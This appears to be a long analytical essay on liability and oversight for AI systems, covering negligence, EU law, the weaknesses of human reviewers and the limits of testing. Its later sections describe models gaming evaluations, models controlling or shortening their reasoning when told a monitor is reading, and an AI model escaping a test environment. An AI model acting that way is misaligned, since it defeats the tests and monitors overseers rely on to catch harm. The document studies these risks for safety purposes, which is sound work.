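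The jury could then infer carelessness from the malfunction alone, as courts have long allowed for accidents that don't usually happen without carelessness. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful. Either way, a developer that had taken reasonable care could still win, so the doctrine does not make developers pay regardless of fault. It mainly helps victims who would otherwise lose because the evidence is hard to get. Unlike Htin's presumption, it would also let a jury decide that following a recognised standard was not enough.

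Ramakrishnan also argues that courts should recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud. Negligence law usually gives no remedy for purely financial loss, so without this duty, a customer defrauded by a carelessly built sales agent might have no claim against anyone.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

The EU has moved closer to strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 and replaces rules from 1985. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and the software's developer as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

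Several presumptions help victims who cannot prove all of this. A court must presume a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, if it did not meet mandatory safety rules, or if the manufacturer failed to produce evidence the court had ordered. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

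The manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, a defence that resembles a plea of inability. If the manufacturer still controls the software after the sale, knowledge available during that time also counts. In 1997 the European Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, whatever the particular manufacturer knew. Like the Roman maxim about impossible obligations, the defence does not excuse having too few reviewers.

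The defence may not cover a fault that nobody could find. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. For some of the period, no test could show which bags of blood carried the virus. The judge held that the defence was unavailable because doctors already knew that some bags would be infected. If courts in the EU take the same approach, an AI developer that knows its models sometimes behave dangerously could not avoid liability by showing that no test would have revealed the particular failure. The ruling does not bind those courts, and they may decide that unpredictable behaviour in a neural network is different.

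The defence may also vary by country. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old rules, and the new Directive lets states keep such exclusions or, within limits, add new ones. Each member state must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, and the victim may have a claim against the state.

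The Directive lets individuals claim compensation for injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of property or data, but not for property or data used for work. It does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, or a model that a developer uses only internally. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and hacked another company's database. The Directive would not have covered the harm, because the victim was a company and OpenAI had not put the model on the market. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault-based claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

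### One fire under four rules

Suppose the company with 5,000 changes a day sells a device that controls home heating, and a customer in the EU installs one in 2027. Months later the company sends out an update. One of its changes, which no human has read, turns off the maximum temperature limit under rare conditions. The customer's boiler overheats and starts a fire, which burns her hand and destroys her kitchen, including a computer she uses only for work. The company's reviewers had read the 500 changes that seemed riskiest that day, but this one looked like routine tidying.

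| Rule | What the customer has to show | How the company could avoid paying |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company omitted a reasonable precaution, and this caused the fire | Show that its precautions were reasonable |
| Negligence with the malfunction doctrine | A clear malfunction caused the fire | Persuade the jury that it took reasonable care |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity qualifies, and it caused the fire | Show that heating controls are in common use |
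| EU Directive | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use, and that it caused the fire | Disprove the defect, or prove that nobody could have discovered it |

The customer might well lose an ordinary negligence case, because the Learned Hand formula did not require the company to read this change. She would have to identify another precaution that the company should have taken, such as an automatic test that rejects any update allowing the water to get too hot. Under the malfunction doctrine, she would not have to identify one at first. But Ramakrishnan designed the doctrine for the behaviour of models, so a court would have to extend it to code that a model wrote.

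She would probably win under the Directive. A heating control that starts a fire has obviously malfunctioned, and anyone who read the change could have found the fault. The company could not argue that the fault entered the product after the sale, because it sent the update itself. It would have to pay for her injury and her kitchen, but not for the computer.

Under a duty of result, a company that had read the riskiest 500 changes would pay the same for this fire as one that had read 200 at random. The careful company benefits by having fewer fires. Such a duty is attractive when nobody can verify how careful a company has been.

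### Would liability hold back useful AI?

Strict liability might discourage developers from offering useful services. Suppose a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong, and the patient dies. If developers have to pay in every such case, they may make their chatbots refuse all medical questions, even if the chatbots save many more patients than they harm. Ramakrishnan argues that this problem is worse for general-purpose models, because much of their benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market for a similar reason.

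Weil responds that governments should subsidise the benefits and make developers pay for the harms, which in principle would give developers the right incentives. But a general subsidy would not persuade a developer to let its chatbot answer a risky medical question. The government would have to reward that kind of answer specifically, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it could run such a scheme.

The objection is strong against making developers pay for every harm their models contribute to, but much weaker in the case of the fire. Customers who buy a heating control get its benefits, so the company can include the cost of occasional fires in the price. The Directive also doesn't make developers pay for every harm, because the product must be defective. A reasonable diagnosis that proves wrong does not by itself show that a chatbot is defective.

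### Harm that no company can pay for

Liability gives a company less reason to be careful when the possible damage exceeds everything it owns. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a developer that has $5 billion in assets, could cause $200 billion of harm, and can choose among safety programmes that reduce the risk by different amounts. If it must pay for any disaster but can lose no more than its assets, the costs are as follows.

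| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus developer's expected loss | Cost plus total expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better than strict liability here because a careful developer can escape liability. On his figures, this helps only if courts don't set the standard of care too high. If they accepted the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer would choose it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If they required the comprehensive programme, the developer would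 be better off keeping the basic one and risking bankruptcy.

The principle that "ought" implies "can" applies to payment too. A company with $5 billion cannot pay for a disaster that does $200 billion of harm, so most victims would get little or nothing. The nuclear industry deals with this problem partly through insurance. The Price-Anderson Act, a US law of 1957, limits liability for a nuclear accident to the most insurance the industry can obtain. Kierans and colleagues say that this gets money to victims quickly, but point out that capping liability does not limit the damage. Ramakrishnan suggests that lawmakers consider making directors personally liable for a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent experts to investigate its risks. That might change directors' behaviour, though their savings would not cover the harm either.

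Even a developer with unlimited funds could not bring back people who had died. Being willing to pay for a death does not make it permissible to cause one, so a developer that treats compensation as a fee for taking deadly risks has misunderstood what it owes. Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, since a test that finds one may be used against them in court. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their risks, and must give independent experts or officials the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that they have done so.

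## The view that human reviewers are the wrong safeguard

The company has too few reviewers, but the fifth view is that they would be a poor safeguard even if there were enough. Its defenders argue that people are bad at watching a system that is nearly always right, and that a developer who asks them to do so mainly gains someone to blame when the system fails.

Suppose ten reviewers can read 200 changes a day between them, or 20 each. If one change in 1,000 has a serious fault, each reviewer sees one about every 50 working days. A reviewer who approved everything unread would be right 99.9% of the time, and she could go for weeks without any sign that she had stopped checking.

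### The Uber crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 100 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. Vasquez was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

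The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But it called such distraction a typical effect of *automation complacency*, the loss of attention in people who monitor a system that usually works. The trade news site TTNews reported that the crash happened only about 45 minutes into her shift. Uber had no effective measures against complacency, and it had switched off the Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them.

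In March 2019, prosecutors said that Uber was not criminally liable (Insurance Journal, *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*, 2019). Vasquez, the backup driver, faced a charge of negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, 2023).

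In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the crash to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation. One reason is that the rules may leave nobody else to blame. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot has worked correctly if it gave the pilot the specified time to take over, so whatever goes wrong afterwards looks like pilot error. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) adds that the operator is often the easiest person to sue. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in AI generally, where a "human in the loop" shifts liability to users and contractors.

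The Uber case supports only part of Elish's argument. Vasquez had a clear view of the road and enough time to react, and she put the phone there herself, so she deserved some of the blame. Prosecutors cleared Uber even though it had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking, which is stronger evidence for the argument. Elish's account of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a clearer example. Operators there made the accident worse by shutting off cooling pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge of the water level they needed to know, and the press still blamed human error.

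Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. By the time the press covered the story, months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. This suggests that a simple remedy is to investigate the system before naming a culprit.

### How well people check machines

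Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for human reviewers. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress the official's freedom to disagree with it, and seven demand that human involvement be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

One problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without properly checking it. Green reports that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI help. This share does not show whether AI help raised or lowered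 their total number of errors.

People also overrule machines when they shouldn't. American judges frequently reject software's advice to release a defendant before trial, and studies have found that they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Telling reviewers to disagree more often would therefore not solve the problem. Explaining the software's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

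*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents make human review harder. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading what they approve, which is called *approval fatigue*. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct if it passes its tests. Fatigue is more evident when reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. A high approval rate alone does not prove fatigue, because a good agent's requests deserve approval.

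Even an alert reviewer may have too much to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, describes a system of five agents that had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and anyone auditing the answer would have had to read 7,230 words.

A reviewer who reads only the answer can miss a faulty method. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a group and then average the results. It used one fly to represent the whole group, and by luck its answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had worked.

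Automation can also erode the skills that reviewers need. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operators get at handling its failures. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Two of its three pilots had flown mostly in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish notes that lost skill may explain why they failed to recover from a stall.

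Mitchell and colleagues conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". The evidence that this happens with AI agents is still thin, consisting largely of programmers' own reports and research on other kinds of automation. Mitchell and colleagues also cite an early study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with AI, but this does not show that the writers would make worse reviewers.

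The rest of the evidence also calls for caution. Most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, and people may behave differently in their own jobs. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls the results mixed and cites cases in which operators caught a machine's errors. Green himself mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of their software's mistakes. The evidence is too varied to show that human review never works, but strong enough that developers should not assume their reviewers are effective without testing them.

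### Committing in advance to defer

If people are bad at checking AI systems' decisions, perhaps some of them should stop checking. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people often mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore an AI system's advice just when it would help them most. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he could not resist the Sirens. Himmelreich argues that decision-makers who know they have this weakness should likewise commit in advance to following the AI, and that others may make the commitment for them if they don't.

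Suppose half of a doctor's cases are easy and half are hard. She is right in 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, and an AI tool is right in 85% of both. If she followed the tool in all the hard cases and none of the easy ones, she would be right 90% of the time. If she mistook every hard case for an easy one, she would never follow the tool and would be right 77.5% of the time. If she always followed it, she would be right 85% of the time. To do better than that, she would have to recognise more than 60% of the hard cases, even if she never mistook an easy case for a hard one.

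The argument is sound for this doctor, but it depends on knowing that the tool is right 85% of the time. A hospital can find that out from later diagnoses. A developer that cannot verify what its system does has no such figure, and so no basis for telling anyone to defer to the system. The calculation also counts every mistake equally. Following the tool with the better average may still be wrong if its rare mistakes are fatal and the doctor's are not.

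### A reviewer with one button

Designers can reduce a reviewer's mistakes by removing her bad options, but this may change how responsible she feels. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. Participants could also reject them all. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

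Participants with one available action made better decisions than the other groups in the first nine emergencies. They also felt less responsible for the crash, but did not hold the developer more responsible. Leaving participants two or four actions instead of six made no significant difference to their decisions or to how responsible they felt. The participants were not experts and nobody was in danger, so professionals might feel differently. Still, the result suggests that a developer can take away a reviewer's choices without anyone noticing that more of the responsibility is now the developer's.

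An operator who feels less responsible for an outcome may actually be less responsible, though the feeling does not prove it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room whose alarm system is so much better than the operator that she should always do what it indicates. Because she adds nothing of her own, she has no causal responsibility for the outcome under the paper's model, and blaming her for trusting the alarm would be unjust. But if she contributes nothing to the outcome, she contributes nothing to safety either, so her employer cannot list her as a precaution.

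### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk AI system while it is in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, so a company that sells an agent for ranking job applicants would have a duty under Article 14. Coding agents are not on the list as such, so the company with 5,000 changes may have no such duty.

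The Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable those people to do. An inspector could easily check some of these requirements, but the most important ones are harder to verify.

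| What overseers must be able to do | What an inspector can easily check | What is harder to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Manuals and training records | Whether they would notice an unfamiliar failure |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Warnings and training | Whether awareness changes what they do |
| Interpret the output correctly | Explanations supplied with the output | Whether they interpret it correctly when busy |
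| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Their written authority | Whether they override it in the right cases |
| Stop the system | Whether the stop button works | Whether they would know when to press it |

The Act requires overseers to have these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualifier is better read as allowing providers to do less when the stakes are lower. Reading it as an exemption for a system too complex for anyone to understand is hard to defend, because Article 14 also requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A more autonomous system therefore calls for stronger measures.

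Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, argues that the Act requires overseers to have an ability that neither regulators nor customers can verify. They can see that a company appointed and trained an overseer, but not whether she would catch a mistake, and her ability declines when the system works well. Bauer proposes that providers promise a large payment if oversight fails, since only a provider with capable overseers could afford that promise.

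The problem is real, but "cannot verify" is too strong. Planted faults can test human reviewers as well as AI monitors, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If a reviewer catches 27 of 30, her true rate for faults of that kind is probably between 73% and 98%. The company would have to repeat the test because her attention or skill could decline, but the result is much better evidence than a training certificate, and a regulator could ask for it.

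*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that in early 2026 the technical standards for oversight were still drafts and the EU's AI Office had issued no guidance specifically on agents. It concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the requirements of the EU AI Act if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace. If this is right, the Act in effect prohibits such agents, much as the duty not to deploy would.

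None of these duties applies yet. Bauer reports that the EU postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws.

### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which makes the critics' case easier to assess. The paper uses *control* for operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's operation. It defines *oversight* more narrowly than most writers do, as governance and after-the-event review that detect failures, correct them or give people reasons to avoid them. Oversight can prevent harm only if it leads to some form of control, such as someone acting on an alarm.

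The Volvo's automatic braking would have been a control. Uber switched it off and left emergency braking to a person who had to be ready at any second. At the software company, a rule that stops agents from changing password settings is a control, and so is a test that automatically rejects dangerous updates. Examining last week's changes for patterns is oversight. A reviewer who approves each change before release is a control only if she can judge the change in the time she has.

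Manheim and Homewood doubt that a human reviewer can tell what a code change will do. They argue that the effects are often unclear even to the people developing the software, so testing the change or proving it correct is more useful than having someone watch as it goes in. In their view, some arrangements keep a person in the loop only to satisfy a formal requirement.

Automatic controls require someone to define in advance what the system must not do. This is feasible for a fuel injector, which does one job in known conditions, but much harder for an agent that can use any website or program. Manheim and Homewood accept that no existing method is enough for some systems. Replacing reviewers with automatic limits therefore works best when the developer also narrows what the agent can do.

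### When the reviewer's excuse counts against the developer

According to Sterz and colleagues, an overseer is effective if she can change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions, and wants to prevent harm. The first three are also the conditions for moral responsibility. So a reviewer who is blameless because she lacked the time, knowledge or power to catch a fault was not an effective safeguard either. A company that defends its reviewer by saying "nobody could have caught that at 20 changes an hour" is also admitting that it released the change without a working check.

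Her inability can even increase what the company owes. Suppose, as before, that the riskiest 500 changes carry $80,000 of expected harm a day, and that an automatic test costing $10,000 a day would catch half of the faults the reviewers miss. The test would be a waste of money if the reviewers missed nothing, but if they are tired and miss half the faults, $40,000 of expected harm remains and the test would prevent $20,000 of it. That is more than the test costs, so under the Learned Hand formula the company now has a duty to run it.

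The company can also help its reviewers do better work. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to ask for fewer approvals and to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. They want deployers to give reviewers breaks, rotate staff, and stop rewarding people for how much they approve. Some of these measures have drawbacks. Tracking how carefully people review is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that users dislike systems designed to make them think harder.

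Neglecting reviewers may also make the agents worse. If a developer trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents learn to sound confident. The developer then has even less reason to trust the approvals.

Green would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. A government agency would have to justify its choice of software in writing, with evidence that its staff can oversee it, and obtain public approval before using it. He gives the example of Detroit, where police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigators, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under Green's rule, the chief would have had to defend that error rate before anyone used the system.

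A reviewer who approves changes unread so that she can go home early is still at fault, as Vasquez was. But her fault does not reduce the company's if the company could have expected it and did nothing.

### Keeping the power to stop

The strongest reply to the critics is that reviewers can refuse to go along with a decision and hear appeals, as well as find errors. If a company removes everyone who can overrule its recruitment agent, a rejected applicant may have no one to reconsider the decision. When OpenAI's training run failed to stop automatically in September 2026, a person had to stop it.

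Most of the critics would keep some human oversight. Green says that governments should not simply abandon it, and Himmelreich wants people out of the loop only in some situations. Passi and Singh want developers and deployers to share responsibility for oversight. They ask deployers to name the people who can halt an agent, withdraw its passwords, order it to redo its work, or contest a result before anyone relies on it.

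These powers don't require anyone to approve every action, so a company can keep them while giving up the approvals that people do badly. But they are of little use without information. A person with a stop button has to know what the agent has done and why that might be a reason to press it. An appeal also comes too late to prevent the first harm, and Green points out that many people lack the knowledge or means to make one.

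The people who hold these powers also need to stay good at the work, so Mitchell and colleagues recommend that they regularly do it without AI. The company with 5,000 changes might have its reviewers write some of the code themselves, though this would slow it down. If it skips this practice to save time, its reviewers' skills may fade, and they may no longer be able to tell when to use their authority to stop its agents.

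## How much of an AI system's behaviour can be verified

The five views differ partly on the facts about how much a developer can check. A developer that could check nearly everything its systems do with modest effort could hardly claim to be unable to verify them, while one that could check almost nothing would struggle to justify deploying anything. Where a real developer falls between these extremes depends largely on how rare failures have to be and how much of a system's reasoning anyone can read.

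### What the theorems rule out

No program can correctly report, for every program it might be given, whether that program will ever delete a company's customer database. The proof is short. Suppose a vendor offers the company with 5,000 changes a day a program called Checker and claims that it can do this.

No program can tell, for every program it is given, whether that program will ever delete a particular database. The proof uses the *halting problem*, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually finish or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, someone could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would finish, and then did the opposite, which is a contradiction. Now suppose that a program called Checker could always tell whether a given program would delete the database. For any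 program X, someone could write a program Y that runs X in a sealed simulation and afterwards deletes the database. Y deletes the database exactly when X finishes, so Checker's report on Y would solve the halting problem for X, and Checker therefore cannot exist.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none does. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, applies this kind of argument to AI. It considers a containment program that would simulate an AI system and stop it if it was going to harm people, and shows that no such program can make that judgement correctly for every possible system.

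### Why a particular system may still be verifiable

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it leaves open whether some checker can handle each program. A few programs do resist proof. One example, which no company needs to release, is a program that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and deletes the database if it finds one. If those axioms are consistent, the program is harmless, but a theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that nobody can prove this from the axioms themselves.

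A checker can also reject whatever it cannot prove safe. The company could reject every change that touches the customer database unless it comes with a proof of safety. This would block some harmless changes, and Rice's theorem implies that any such checker must sometimes block them. But the company can have its agents rewrite a rejected change in a form that is easier to check.

Containment does not have to depend on predicting what a system will do. A program with no access to a database cannot delete it, whatever its code contains. But containment works only if the barrier holds, and barriers can fail, as one did when an OpenAI system got onto the internet during training. It also works only for harms that a barrier can block, which excludes bad medical advice given to a user who asked for advice.

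The proofs also assume unlimited time and memory. A language model produces each word through a fixed number of calculations, so nothing about a single answer is undecidable. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments could receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 fragments, which is far too many to test. Mathematical methods can cover many inputs at once, and in 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used one to prove several safety properties of neural networks designed to help drones avoid collisions. Each of those networks had only 300 artificial neurons, and the time such proofs take can grow exponentially with the size of the network. It is also much harder to define harmless advice than a safe distance for a drone.

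The size of the model and the vagueness of the requirement prevent a developer from verifying its chatbot, so a developer that cites Rice's theorem as the reason is mistaken. It can reduce both obstacles by giving the system a narrower job.

### How many tests a rare failure takes

When developers cannot prove how a system will behave, they rely on testing. By the rule of thumb used in the comparison with medicines, testers need about 3/*p* independent trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a system fails at a rate below *p*, or three million trials for a rate of one in a million. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), where ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. For the same rate, 99% confidence requires about 4.6 million trials without a failure. If the test plan allows one failure, 95% confidence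 requires about 4.7 million.

How long three million trials take depends on the task. Running 1,000 copies of a model, a developer can finish in three weeks if each trial takes ten minutes, but needs more than eight years if each takes a day, as some agents' tasks now do. Testing self-driving cars is slower still. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were no deadlier than American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

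A trial also counts as failure-free only if its checker would have noticed a failure. If checkers recognise a share *d* of failures, they see failures at a rate of *p* × *d*, and the number of trials needed rises to about 3/(*p* × *d*).

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials if checkers recognise every failure | If they recognise half | If they recognise one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
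| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 6 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 6 billion | 30 billion |

For work that nobody can fully check, *d* is unknown. The UK's AI Security Institute faced this problem when it used an AI monitor to find cheating in its tests. It estimated how much the monitor missed by comparing the monitor's results with cases that researchers had identified by hand. The method is sensible, but it cannot show how many cases both the monitor and the researchers missed.

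Reviewing every change by hand quickly becomes impossible. The company's agents would produce three million changes in 600 days. Its reviewers, who together can read 200 a day, would need 41 years to read them all.

A second safeguard can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an agent's dangerous mistakes cause harm only if an automatic barrier fails to stop them. If the agent makes such a mistake less than once in 1,000 tasks, and the barrier misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those mistakes, harm occurs less than once in a million tasks. Testers need only about 3,000 trials for each, or 6,000 instead of three million. They can test the barrier by planting mistakes, as with AI monitors. But if the barrier tends to miss the particular mistakes the agent makes, multiplying the two rates greatly underestimates the risk of harm.

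### When tests do not resemble use

All these figures hold only if the trials are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. Suppose that 99% of a coding agent's work resembles its tests and 1% doesn't, perhaps because some customers run an old operating system that the testers never tried. The agent passes three million tests, but on the old operating system it causes a serious failure once in 1,000 tasks. Its overall failure rate is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, ten times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. At 100,000 tasks a day, that is about one failure every day. Another ten million tests of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because none of them would run on the old operating system.

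Similar tests also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. If testers make three million cases by changing the names and dates in 1,000 templates, and whether the agent fails depends on the template, they have only 1,000 trials. If the agent passes them all, the testers can rule out a failure rate above about three in 1,000. They may have to start again when the developer changes the model, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Attackers, moreover, choose inputs deliberately, so a prompt that would occur by chance once in a billion tasks may occur every day once someone has found and shared it.

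Developers can deal with some of these problems by building tests from records of real use and by sampling unusual situations more heavily. This is harder when the system can distinguish tests from real use.

### Models that recognise a test

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests *evaluation awareness*. If the model also changes its behaviour when it recognises a test, they call this *evaluation gaming*. According to Taylor's (2026) summary of the AI Security Institute's report *Loss of Oversight*, evaluation gaming already threatens the validity of some alignment audits, the tests developers use to look for unwanted tendencies before release.

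Recent models very often raise the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the institute's December findings by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's system card, the document it publishes about a model's abilities and risks, as reporting more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

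In the worst case, the model would always behave well when it considered that it might be in a test. If it considered this in 96% of three million trials, only the other 120,000 would be evidence about how it behaves when the thought does not arise. Those trials could rule out a failure rate above one in 40,000, which is far higher than one in a million.

A model that considers whether it is being tested may not conclude that it is, and may behave the same way even if it does, so its test results may still show how it behaves in use. Researchers can check for a difference by comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, which puts that run in the wrong group. Evidence from use therefore matters more as models get better at recognising tests, and developers can collect it only if they can tell what a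 model in use is doing.

### How good monitoring is now

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examined how long that advantage might last. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, academia and other organisations, and reviewed the research literature.

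In its summary of the report, AISI states that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. Taylor, writing for himself, calls current oversight "pretty decent". But this oversight depends on properties that models may not keep, such as reasoning in text that people can read. The report lists more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. It concludes that oversight probably will get worse without intervention, and that newer methods are not yet mature enough to make up for the loss. In the report's ratings, "likely" means a 55–75% chance that a given development will happen before AI systems fully automate AI research.

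These are expert judgements, and the experts disagreed on important points, including whether developers will switch to models that reason without text, and whether watching and blocking a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm even if its reasoning were hidden. The institute also warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on. The institute then began tracking these properties in its own tests of new models. By December, Taylor and colleagues had found that many were weakening, some faster than expected.

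### Control over the reasoning text

Reading a model's reasoning is less useful if the model can control what that reasoning reveals. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published in March 2026, measured this control in 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. The researchers gave each model ordinary problems with an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lower case, and counted how often it complied. The instructions were harmless, but a model that cannot keep an ordinary word out of its reasoning may also be unable to keep out signs of misbehaviour.

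*Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* tested whether models could follow instructions about how to reason. No model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest score was 0.1%. According to the study's conference abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in only 5% of cases when asked to reason about a genetics problem without the word "chromosome". Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction but kept breaking it. Telling models they were being monitored raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that models' ability to control their reasoning was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, and promised to report scores for future models.

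The figure rose quickly. When reasoning ran to about 1,000 word fragments, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, which reported on Astra's system card. Astra also sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. The March conclusion was sound for the models available then, but within the year it was no longer a reason to trust new ones.

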